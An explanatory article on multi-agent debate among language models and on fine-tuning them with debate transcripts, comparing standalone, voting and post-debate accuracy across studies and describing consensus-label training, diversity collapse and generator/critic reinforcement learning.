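# Multi-agent debate fine-tuning and the accuracy of language models' standalone answers

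## Multi-agent debate and the accuracies it reports

Multi-agent debate is a procedure for getting better answers from a large language model. Several copies of the model, called agents, answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After one or more such rounds, the group's final answer is usually the one that most copies give. The original procedure uses only prompts and doesn't change the model. In multi-agent debate fine-tuning, researchers also train the model on these discussions, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes.

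Papers on multi-agent debate fine-tuning mostly report higher accuracy on tests of mathematics and reasoning. The reported accuracy may be that of one model answering alone or of a group of copies that debate and then vote. The group's accuracy can rise a good deal while the single model's hardly changes, so the meaning of a reported gain depends on how the debate runs and which answers the researchers count.

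### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first posted in May 2023, describes the version of multi-agent debate that much later work starts from. In one of its illustrations, a school word problem, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. The correct answer is 595, including 140 rubies and 280 emeralds.

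In the first round, each of the two agents sees only the question. Agent 2 correctly answers 595. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as unknown, tries a few values and answers 225. The researchers then copy each agent's full response, including its reasoning, into the other's prompt and ask for an updated answer. In the second round, Agent 2 stays at 595. Agent 1 now uses the correct figure of 140 rubies, but it mistakenly subtracts 35 from the number of emeralds and answers 560. After one more exchange, it corrects that error too, and both agents answer 595.

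Du and colleagues took the majority answer if the agents still disagreed at the end, but most debates ended in agreement, with a consensus rate of about 89% on grade-school maths. They found the models rather "agreeable" and suspected that this came from earlier training to follow instructions and please users. In some of the debates included in the paper, the agents converge on a wrong number. Prompts that encouraged agents to keep their own opinions for longer slowed the convergence and improved the final answers.

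Agents that read each other's reasoning can reach a correct answer that none of them gave at first, which a vote over their first answers cannot do. In one of the paper's arithmetic examples, three agents evaluating 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 first answered 236, −214 and 210. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 160. Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing the reasoning. Accuracy on grade-school maths was 85.0% when agents saw each other's working and final answers, but 81.6% when they saw only the final answers.

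### The gains reported in 2023

The main experiments used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with three agents and two rounds. On 100 grade-school problems, a single agent scored 77%, a majority vote over independent answers 81%, and debate 85%. On 100 arithmetic expressions, the scores were 67%, 75% and about 82%. To make the comparison fair, Du and colleagues took the vote over six independent answers, the same number of responses that three agents produce in two rounds.

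With only a hundred questions, each of the grade-school figures has a standard error of around four points, as large as the gap between debate and voting. The order also held in repeat tests on two other sets of grade-school problems, which is more persuasive. Over the three sets, debate averaged 83.3%, voting 77.7% and the single agent 73.7%. Ten debating agents also beat a vote over fifty independent answers, by 89% to 85%. With GPT-4 on harder competition problems, debate reached 56%, the single agent 47% and the vote 45%.

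These results come from models that are long outdated, and they are now mostly of historical interest. The paper's lasting contribution was a suggestion in its closing pages. Debate takes a lot of computation because every question needs several agents and several rounds, so Du and colleagues proposed distilling the group's final answer back into the original model, that is, training the model to give that answer directly. In MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023), Yilun Du said that models could use debates as training data to improve themselves with less reliance on human feedback. If distillation works as hoped, a single copy of the model should answer better without any debate.

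### Four accuracies, and the parts of a gain

Four different numbers can come out of a single debate experiment.

*Standalone accuracy* is how often a single model answers correctly when given only the question and one attempt. Agents in the first round of a debate answer under the same conditions, so the average accuracy of their first answers estimates standalone accuracy, provided the prompt is the same.

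*First-round vote accuracy* is how often the majority of several independent answers is right, before any agent has read another's.

*Average accuracy after debate* is how often an individual agent is right in the final round, after reading its peers' solutions. It is easy to confuse with standalone accuracy, which also scores agents one at a time but without showing them other agents' solutions.

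*Post-debate accuracy* is how often the group's final answer is right. The final answer is the majority answer in the last round, unless a study uses another rule.

An invented example shows how far apart they can lie. Suppose a base model scores 50% alone. Researchers train it on debates, run the trained copies as a group, and report 62%, a gain of 12 points. On inspection, the trained model scores 52% alone and 56% by first-round vote. The gain then splits into three parts:

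62 − 50 = (52 − 50) + (56 − 52) + (62 − 56) = 2 + 4 + 6

Two points of the accuracy gain come from the model itself, four from voting, and six from reading the other agents' answers. The last part, called the exchange gain, is post-debate vote accuracy minus first-round vote accuracy. Someone who downloads the trained model and queries it once per question gets only the two points from the model itself.

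A second baseline to check is debate among copies of the base model, without fine-tuning. Suppose these copies score 53% by a vote on their first-round answers and 59% after discussion.

| Accuracy in the invented example | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| First-round vote | 53% | 56% | +3 |
| Average after debate | 57% | 60% | +3 |
| Post-debate vote | 59% | 62% | +3 |

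Training adds three points to the group's accuracy, and running the original model several times would have given the other nine. The exchange gain is six points both before and after training, so in this example training did not improve the agents' use of one another's answers. A paper that compares only the trained group with the lone base model would not show either result, even if all its figures were correct.

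Few studies separate single-model accuracy from group accuracy as clearly as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025), which measured all four accuracies and used the untrained group's debate score as the group's baseline. One of its trained models, a three-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 66.7% in the first round on grade-school problems. Copies of the model averaged 70.6% after reading one another's answers, and their final vote was right 73.8% of the time, about seven points above the first-round average. The abstract needs careful reading because it puts a group gain of 26.87 points on one benchmark beside a single-model gain of 21.51 points on another. In *MADA-RL* (2026), a study of debate training for compact models, the headline score is the average of the trained agents that generate answers, not the score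 of a group vote.

### How the training works

Debate fine-tuning uses methods from ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Three families of methods are common.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses that researchers select. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write those responses, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In debate work, the examples are typically responses that ended on the answer the researchers want. SFT alone does not use the responses that ended on other answers.

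Preference training uses both preferred and rejected responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, which trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each response, DPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training started, then updates the model to raise that ratio for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score responses, a step that DPO omits. A related method, KTO, uses single responses, each labeled good or bad. This suits debates, where the agents often nearly all agree and there are few losing responses to pair with the winning ones.

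In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to a question, a scoring rule grades each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Training repeats this cycle. In a simple example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the model must add all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from each response and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

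The algorithms differ mainly in how they decide whether a score was better than expected. PPO, the older standard, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the score. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares each response's score with the average of its group. If two of eight responses score 1, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version a correct response counts as 0.75 above average and a wrong one as 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

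All three families need a way to tell good responses from bad, and debate training methods differ in the labels they use for this. A ground-truth label is the known correct answer to the training question. A consensus label is the group's majority answer, used when no correct answer has been supplied. In the treasure chest question, the ground-truth label is 595. If two of the three agents had ended with 560, the consensus label would have been 560, and training would have rewarded the mistake.

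Consensus labels require only a list of questions, but drawing more samples does not fix some of their errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a majority label can be wrong. A small sample may miss the answer the model favours, which drawing more responses fixes. Or the model may favour a wrong answer, in which case more responses only make the wrong label more certain. The votes alone cannot show whether a confident majority is right. Wang and colleagues analyse votes over independent answers. Discussion before the vote might correct some of those errors, as it did in the arithmetic example, but it might also lead agents to abandon correct answers.

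### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check a final answer. Three collections of problems appear again and again.

- GSM8K is the set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released. The treasure chest is typical of its level.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five grades of difficulty. Many studies test on a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
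- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for top performers in an earlier round. As *SOD* (2026) describes it, each year brings two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points, and a single run is an unreliable measure of accuracy. Careful studies average over many attempts. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training teams of models, reports the average over 64 attempts. It also reports "pass@64", which normally means the share of problems that at least one of the 64 attempts solves. Pass@64 does not measure standalone accuracy. It can never be lower than the average and can be far higher.

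The strongest current models have little left to gain on these tests. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for frontier models on AIME. Debate fine-tuning studies tend to use much smaller models, which still have room to improve. Samanta and colleagues, for example, used models with two to eight billion parameters. These benchmarks can no longer easily show whether a gain at that size would carry over to a frontier model.

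In AI safety, "debate" also has an older meaning, a contest in which models argue against each other before a judge who may know less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors published this proposal in 2018, and Du and colleagues name it as the closest earlier work to theirs. Their agents have no judge and no opposing sides to defend.

Some recent work aims to improve both the single model and the group. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), for instance, trains one model to solve problems alone and to take part in debates, and reports improvement in both. Such results make it possible to examine whether accuracy gains from training on debates include better standalone answers, which group scores don't measure.

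## The view that voting explains most of debate's gain

Sceptics argue that when models have no debate training, most of the improvement from debate comes from a vote over their independent first-round answers, and that reading each other's answers adds little on average. If they are right, a vote over independent samples would produce training labels about as good as a debate's, with less computation.

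### How much a vote can add

Take questions with two possible answers and three agents who are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote scores 64.8%, almost five points more than one agent, although no agent has learned anything from another. With five such agents, the vote scores 68.3%. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the agents are weak. If each is right 40% of the time, a vote of three scores 35.2%.

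When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and its errors fall evenly on three wrong answers. A vote among three agents, with ties broken at random, is then right 44.8% of the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves more generally that if the correct answer is the most likely single answer, a vote over enough independent agents will almost certainly find it. The paper's general bound applies only when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. In this example, that means more than 4/0.2² = 100 agents.

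A benchmark average can also be a poor guide to how voting will affect accuracy. A model that averages 60% on two-choice questions might be right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% on the rest. A majority vote of three agents then scores 97.2% on the easy half and 21.6% on the hard half, for an average of 59.4%, slightly worse than one agent. Voting works best when errors differ from one answer to the next, as arithmetic slips tend to, and worst when a model repeats the same misconception.

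### A model of agents who only count

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation of why discussion would add so little to the vote. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. A tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one amounts to a 60% belief in the correct answer. Formally, the tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard description of uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The debate then runs as follows:

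1. Each agent draws a set of answer probabilities from its Dirichlet distribution and picks an answer at random according to them. Over many draws, it gives each answer in proportion to its tally.
2. Each agent reads the answers of its neighbours in the debate, a group that includes itself.
3. For every answer it reads, the agent adds one to that answer's tally. The new tallies are its belief for the next round.

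Let S be the sum of an agent's tallies, p its belief in the correct answer and n the number of answers it reads. Let q be the average belief in the correct answer among the agents who gave those answers. On average, nq of the answers are correct, so:

expected new belief = (Sp + nq) / (S + n)

If q equals p, the right-hand side is p. The agent's belief may rise or fall in any particular debate, but its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A sequence with this property, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is called a martingale.

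For example, suppose three agents each start with a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 against it, which gives them a shared 60% belief in the correct answer. After one exchange, that belief becomes 75% if all three answered correctly, 62.5% if two did, 50% if one did and 37.5% if none did. The average of these figures, weighted by how likely each case is, is still exactly 60%.

The condition that q equals p holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbors, or when different models debate. The update rule is a more demanding assumption, because each answer adds one to a tally regardless of whether it is right or what reasoning supports it. The arithmetic example from Du and colleagues, in which all three agents moved to a correct answer that none had given at first, doesn't fit this rule. Under the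 rule, three votes for other numbers could only have lowered the agents' belief in the correct one.

Choi and colleagues' theorem also covers only each agent's belief, which corresponds to average accuracy after debate rather than the accuracy of the group's vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it more broadly, as a proof that debate cannot surpass majority voting in expectation. Average accuracy and voting accuracy can diverge because agents who have read the same answers tend to be right or wrong together. In the example with three agents at 60%, the vote's accuracy falls from 64.8% in the first round to 64.2% after one exchange. If the agents start at 40%, with tallies of 2 and 3, it rises from 35.2% to 35.8%. The exchange gain in the model is therefore small here, but it isn't exactly zero and can be positive or negative.

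### Voting against debate in experiments

Choi and colleagues compared debate among five agents with a vote over five independent answers, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their results after two rounds of debate in the standard layout, in which every agent reads all the others' answers. The final answer is the one the majority of agents give.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
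|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.7 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two responses) | 49.7 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 73.8 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

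A single agent averaged 72.1% with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama. Choi and colleagues tried nine versions of debate, combining three layouts with three lengths, and none had a higher average than the vote on either model. Voting also takes only five responses per question, while a two-round debate takes at least ten. With larger models, the two methods scored about the same. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by vote and at most 94.0% by debate. On each of four tests, three GPT-4 agents scored within a point of their first-round vote after one round of debate.

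Qwen's votes beat its debates on average only because of the two mathematical tests. On the five multiple-choice tests, its debates averaged 70.3% and its votes 69.1%. Llama's votes were more accurate than its debates on both kinds of test.

The evidence for the martingale is also mixed. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and found that it mostly stayed flat. But Qwen's average on arithmetic starts at 54.0%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% alone, and its average on GSM8K starts at 77.4%, compared with 87.1% alone. If round one in these series means the round after the first exchange, as it does in the paper's notation, debate immediately lowered accuracy, which the theorem does not predict, and accuracy levelled off only afterward.

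The way answers are extracted can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format that a program could find reliably, Qwen scored 88.7% on GSM8K by debate and 94.0% by vote. When they used the extraction method of Du and colleagues instead, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from answers that the program failed to extract.

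The sceptics' strongest point, based on a larger comparison, is that debate uses more computation than voting without being more accurate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models and matched each debate of three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Across four tests, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the nine-answer vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because agents reread one another's responses in every round. In an early version of the comparison, debate was 1.8 points behind, until Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long transcripts were overflowing the models' context windows, the limit on how much text a model can take in.

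Their results also show that exchanging answers can improve accuracy even when debate only ties with voting at equal compute. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote before any exchange to 87.2% after the agents read one another's answers once, then stayed flat through five rounds. But when Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 three-model teams, a vote over nine answers beat three rounds of debate by about one point. Extra samples were therefore at least as good a use of a fixed amount of compute, though the 2.6-point gain is still relevant to whether the agents learn from one another.

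### When discussion turns right answers wrong

Debate may also make answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They tested ten line-ups, some with three copies of one model and some mixed, and compared the majority answer before discussion with the one after two rounds.

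On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in all ten line-ups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell in seven, and one Llama agent with two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose in six line-ups and fell in four. Each test used 100 questions in each of five runs, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the consistent fall on CommonsenseQA is harder to attribute to chance.

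Wynn and colleagues then found that more individual agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which is when keeping it matters most. The researchers also tested a prompt telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The prompt did not reliably reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

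Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite balance, with corrections outnumbering harmful changes. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an accounting identity that helps explain how both findings can be true. Compared with a first-round vote, debate gains when it rescues a correct answer that only a minority gave or produces a correct answer that nobody gave, and it loses when it overturns a correct majority. Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority has the correct answer on 12, and nobody has it on 18. A debate that rescues four of the 12 and solves one of the 18 gains five questions. If it also overturns the correct answer on five of the 70, the net gain is zero. A small difference in how readily a model yields to its peers can therefore determine whether debate appears to work.

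The form of the debate also matters. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, compared several ways of using one seven-billion-parameter model, Pangu-7B. When the agents read one another's solutions and an aggregator chose the most frequent answer, accuracy was higher than with a single response by 0.4 points on hard arithmetic word problems, 3.4 on science questions and 1.2 on programming. When one agent had to argue for a solution, another had to oppose it and a third judged, accuracy fell by 13.3, 4.4 and 5.5 points respectively. Having the model criticise and revise its own solution raised accuracy by 4.9 to 6.1 points.

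Those figures are for the model answering directly. With its step-by-step reasoning mode on, the single model was much stronger, and debate added 1.5 points on the science questions, the only test for which Li and colleagues report debate results in that mode. Their findings support the sceptics mainly because debate's gains were modest. They did not compare debate with a vote over independent answers, so even those gains might come from voting.

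### Replies from theory and experiment

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from different assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion. They treat each response as evidence about a hidden concept that determines the right answer. As Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, at least one agent must begin with a response that fits the true concept better than any false one. Other agents that read this response shift towards the truth, and under some further conditions the debate beats a majority vote on the initial answers.

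Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible descriptions of different situations. The disagreement is then about whether a correct response influences its readers more than a wrong one does. Choi and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and Hu and colleagues assume that it can. Neither theorem shows which assumption fits a particular language model.

Zhao and colleagues tested this view using debates in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers. They removed every stated answer from the agents' reasoning, then showed a model either correct or incorrect reasoning, matched for length. In all four combinations of model and test, the model favoured the right answer more after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning. Agents that only counted votes would have responded the same way to both, because the votes had been removed.

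Whether this sensitivity is strong enough for debate to beat voting depends on the model. In the same study, untrained debate among four agents averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, while a vote over 20 answers averaged 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain from discussion. A single set of 60 questions on morality accounts for 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead with Qwen3-4B. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

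These experiments give sceptics a good case against spending computation on untrained debate, but a weaker one against training models to debate. Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which an agent that once gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers, and it overstates debate's benefit because it also preserves lucky guesses. Still, the result gives a rough idea of how much accuracy agents lose by giving up correct answers.

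The martingale theorem describes agents that count their peers' answers without judging them, but training might teach agents to judge. Researchers often know the answers during training, so they can reward agents for keeping a right answer under pressure or for recognising one in a peer's response. Wynn and colleagues suggest penalising conformity that lacks support. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach agents to state their confidence and consider that of their peers. They prove that belief can drift towards the correct answer when confidence tracks correctness, and report better results than both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* similarly extends the martingale model to agents that criticise what they read.

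## Fine-tuning separate generators and critics

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made an early case for training the debaters instead of only prompting them. Their method trains copies of one model to specialize as generators, which write the first answers to a question, or critics, which read and revise those answers.

### How the group learns from its own debates

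The method needs training questions but no correct answers. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Three copies of the model debate each question for two rounds.
2. The majority answer at the end of the debate becomes the consensus label.
3. Each generator trains on the first-round responses that its own copy wrote, but only on those whose answer matches the label.
4. Each critic trains on those of its own copy's debates that ended on the label. In some of them, the copy began with a different answer and corrected itself. In the others, it had the label's answer from the start and kept it.
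5. The trained generators and critics debate together, and their debates can supply the data for another iteration.

All of this training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If copies 1 and 3 first answer 595 to the treasure chest question, copy 2 answers 225, and all three agree on 595 after reading one another's answers, generators 1 and 3 each get a training example and generator 2 gets none. Critic 2 gets an example of correcting an answer, and critics 1 and 3 get examples of keeping the same answer.

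The weight w is the share of corrections in the critics' fine-tuning data, and the remaining 1 − w is answers that stayed the same. Both are needed because a critic trained only on corrections might learn to change every answer it starts from, and one trained only on unchanged answers might learn never to change any.

If two copies agree on a wrong answer, that answer becomes the consensus label. When a third copy holds the right answer until the end, its debate never enters a critic's training data, because the copy didn't finish on the label, but when it switches to their answer, the debate counts as a successful correction. Wynn and colleagues found that agents tend to abandon a right answer that no other agent shares. Training on consensus labels therefore does nothing to correct this tendency and could strengthen it.

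### How repeated self-training loses variety

Subramaniam and colleagues split the good responses into separate training sets, rather than pooling them to train one model, because models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to produce less varied responses.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters could improve by training on responses they had selected themselves. In each round, a model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own responses as right or wrong, and trained on the ones it had judged right. The paper measured the possible gain as the accuracy of the selected responses minus the accuracy of all the responses. If 60% of all responses are right and 66% of the selected ones are, a model that learned to imitate the selection perfectly would gain six points. This difference shrank almost to zero within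 two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models.

Song and colleagues also tracked pass@k, the share of questions that at least one of k responses solves. Over the rounds, it rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more reliable on a single attempt but lost some correct solutions they had previously found only occasionally. Song and colleagues suspect that training eliminated these solutions because the models could not recognise rare correct answers.

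The same thing happens, more severely, when the majority answer is used as the label. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the MATH training questions with TTRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model's responses for agreeing with the majority of its other responses. On AIME 2024, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 12.1%, but its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 23.2%.

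When they trained the same model on the 30 AIME 2024 questions themselves, still without answers, it scored 16.7% on those questions by both measures. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each question either every time or never. In effect, it had settled on one answer per question, which was right for five of the 30. Copies of such a model would all give the same first answer, so neither voting nor debate could improve on a single copy.

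Wrong labels speed the process up. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each time training rewards a popular wrong answer, that answer takes a larger share of the next vote, so it wins by a wider margin. Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so this happens most on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

Evidence is mixed on how much correct labels help preserve the diversity of a model's responses. Song and colleagues found no loss of diversity when they selected responses with ground-truth labels. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) does find a loss in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It attributes much of the loss to continued training on problems that the model already solves, which reinforces the responses it already favors without teaching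 it anything new. Those experiments used seven-billion-parameter models and a single training set.

### Why separate data might help

If three copies of a model train on one pooled dataset, they end up as the same model again. If each copy trains on its own successful responses, small differences between them can grow. For example, a copy that happened to solve several problems with algebra then trains on more algebra, while another may drift towards trying cases. The project page for *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) gives this as the reason for training each generator only on its own responses.

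The copies start out identical, so their datasets differ only through random sampling in the first iteration, and any real specialisation has to develop later. Subramaniam and colleagues used two measures to track the variety of responses on MATH over several iterations. The group's variety held steady on one measure and increased on the other, while the variety of a single repeatedly tuned model's responses dropped.

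This preserves variety between the models but not within each one. Every generator still trains on its own output, so its range of outputs can narrow just as a lone model's does. The group may still work well together because its members are narrow in different ways, but someone who uses only one of them doesn't benefit from those differences.

A separate experiment suggests that splitting the data can also help the individual models, though not at first. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then retrained the copies on their own generated text for ten rounds. They measured how well each copy predicted real text and averaged the scores. A single model with all the data did best at first but deteriorated quickly, while sixteen models,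 each with a sixteenth of the data, started badly and improved. The group of four had the best average score over all ten rounds.

This work is only loosely comparable to debate training. The models in the main experiment had about 125 million parameters, and predicting text is a different task from solving problems. Hodel and West also pooled and shuffled all the models' output before each round and redistributed it among them, whereas Subramaniam and colleagues gave each model only its own. Hodel and West's results are therefore evidence for using several models, but not for training each one only on its own responses.

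A single model can also preserve variety. Zhou and colleagues kept the majority label but rewarded unusual reasoning more. A response that agreed with the majority scored between 0.5 and 1, depending on how different its reasoning was from the rest, and one that disagreed scored between −1 and −0.5. They also changed the update rule to keep the model's output more random. The four-billion-parameter model they trained on the AIME 2024 questions scored 20.6% on a single attempt and 40.9% at pass@16, compared with 16.7% on both before these changes.

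### What the trained group gained

In their main experiments, Subramaniam and colleagues used 500 training questions and 500 test questions from each benchmark. Each debate had three agents and two rounds, and its final answer was the majority answer in the last round. They tested GPT-3.5 and three open models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. The table shows the results on MATH after one iteration of training.

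| Accuracy on MATH (%) | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, alone | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 |
| Base model, after debate | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Separate generators and critics, after debate | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |
| One jointly tuned model, after debate | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
| One jointly tuned model, alone | 48.9 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 |

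Compared with a single copy of the base model, the trained group scored 5.9 to 13.8 points higher, with an average gain of 10.9. Debate among untrained copies accounts for 5.8 points of that average, and training added the other 5.1. Training added a similar amount for all four models, between 4.3 and 5.8 points, which is more convincing than any single result would be. With 500 questions, most of the MATH scores have standard errors of about two points.

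The comparison with a single jointly tuned model tests specialisation more directly. Copies of that model scored 2.0 to 5.0 points lower in debate than the separate specialists. The critics seem to account for much of the difference. With tuned generators but no tuned critics, GPT-3.5 scored 50.8%, less than untrained copies scored in debate. Tuning a model to write first answers may therefore make it worse at using other agents' answers, at least in that case.

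The strongest evidence for separate training comes from repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Over five iterations on MATH, the group's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. A single fine-tuned model stopped improving after the first iteration, and its accuracy then declined. Song and colleagues found the same plateau, and training on separate data appears to have postponed it. How long separate data can postpone it is unknown, since five iterations is a short run and the labels still come from the group's own votes.

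Keeping the specialists apart adds to the cost of debate, because the researchers have to train and store several copies of the model.

### What one model gained

Subramaniam and colleagues come closest to measuring standalone accuracy after training in the last row of the table, a test they call "Single-agent FT w/o Debate". On MATH, the tuned GPT-3.5 gained 2.1 points, Phi-3 4.6, Mistral 0.6 and LLaMA-3 2.0. The average gain is 2.3 points, about a fifth of the trained group's gain.

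None of these gains is large compared with the uncertainty. If two scores each have a standard error of two points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of almost three. Testing both models on the same questions may reduce that somewhat, and all four changes are upward, so a small real improvement is more likely than none. But the results fall far short of showing that fine-tuning can give a model answering alone the full benefit of a debate. Debate raised GPT-3.5's score by 8.9 points before fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning raised its score answering alone by only 2.1.

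Mistral's result on grade-school math problems is the exception. Its standalone accuracy on GSM rose from 35.6% to 51.2%, close to the 52.6% that copies that had not been fine-tuned reached by debating. Du and colleagues had hoped distillation would produce this kind of result.

Some of this jump may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Song and colleagues found that their 7B and 14B models improved in the first round by more than the selected responses could account for, because training had also taught them to put the final answer in the required format. A weak base model that often breaks the format has more to gain from this. Scoring Mistral's answers before and after training with a more forgiving extraction method would show how much of the 15.6 points came from formatting. GPT-3.5 already did well on these problems, and its standalone accuracy on GSM did not rise.

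The model in this test is also a single jointly tuned replacement for the specialists rather than one of them. Subramaniam and colleagues report no score for a specialised generator answering alone, even in their appendices. This omission matters most for the five-iteration runs, where a generator had the most time to improve or to narrow. The group's accuracy of 66.0% could come from good individual generators or from mediocre ones whose mistakes the critics correct.

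### Reinforcement learning with known answers

*MADA-RL*, from July 2026, reports the missing measurement for a similar team. It keeps the division into generators and critics but trains them by reinforcement learning, using ground-truth labels instead of the group's vote. The base model has 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from the responses of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained three generators and three critics with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

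They also gave each generator its own 7,500 mathematics problems, so the datasets differed in their questions and not just in the sampled responses. They trained the generators alone, using GRPO. The reward was 2 for a correct answer, plus or minus up to 0.5 for length, with shorter solutions scoring higher. The trained generators then answered the questions, and the critics trained on those questions together with the three generators' responses.

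A critic's training signal depends on how well the generators did:

signal = 2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy) + length score

Correctness is 1 or 0, and these examples ignore length. If one of the three generators is right, a correct critic gets 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1.33 and a wrong one gets −0.67. If no generator is right, a correct critic gets 2 and a wrong one gets 0. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2. This is meant to reward critics more for fixing the generators' mistakes than for repeating their correct answers. Because the label is the true answer, a critic can also earn a reward for contradicting a unanimous group, which is impossible with the consensus labels of Subramaniam and colleagues.

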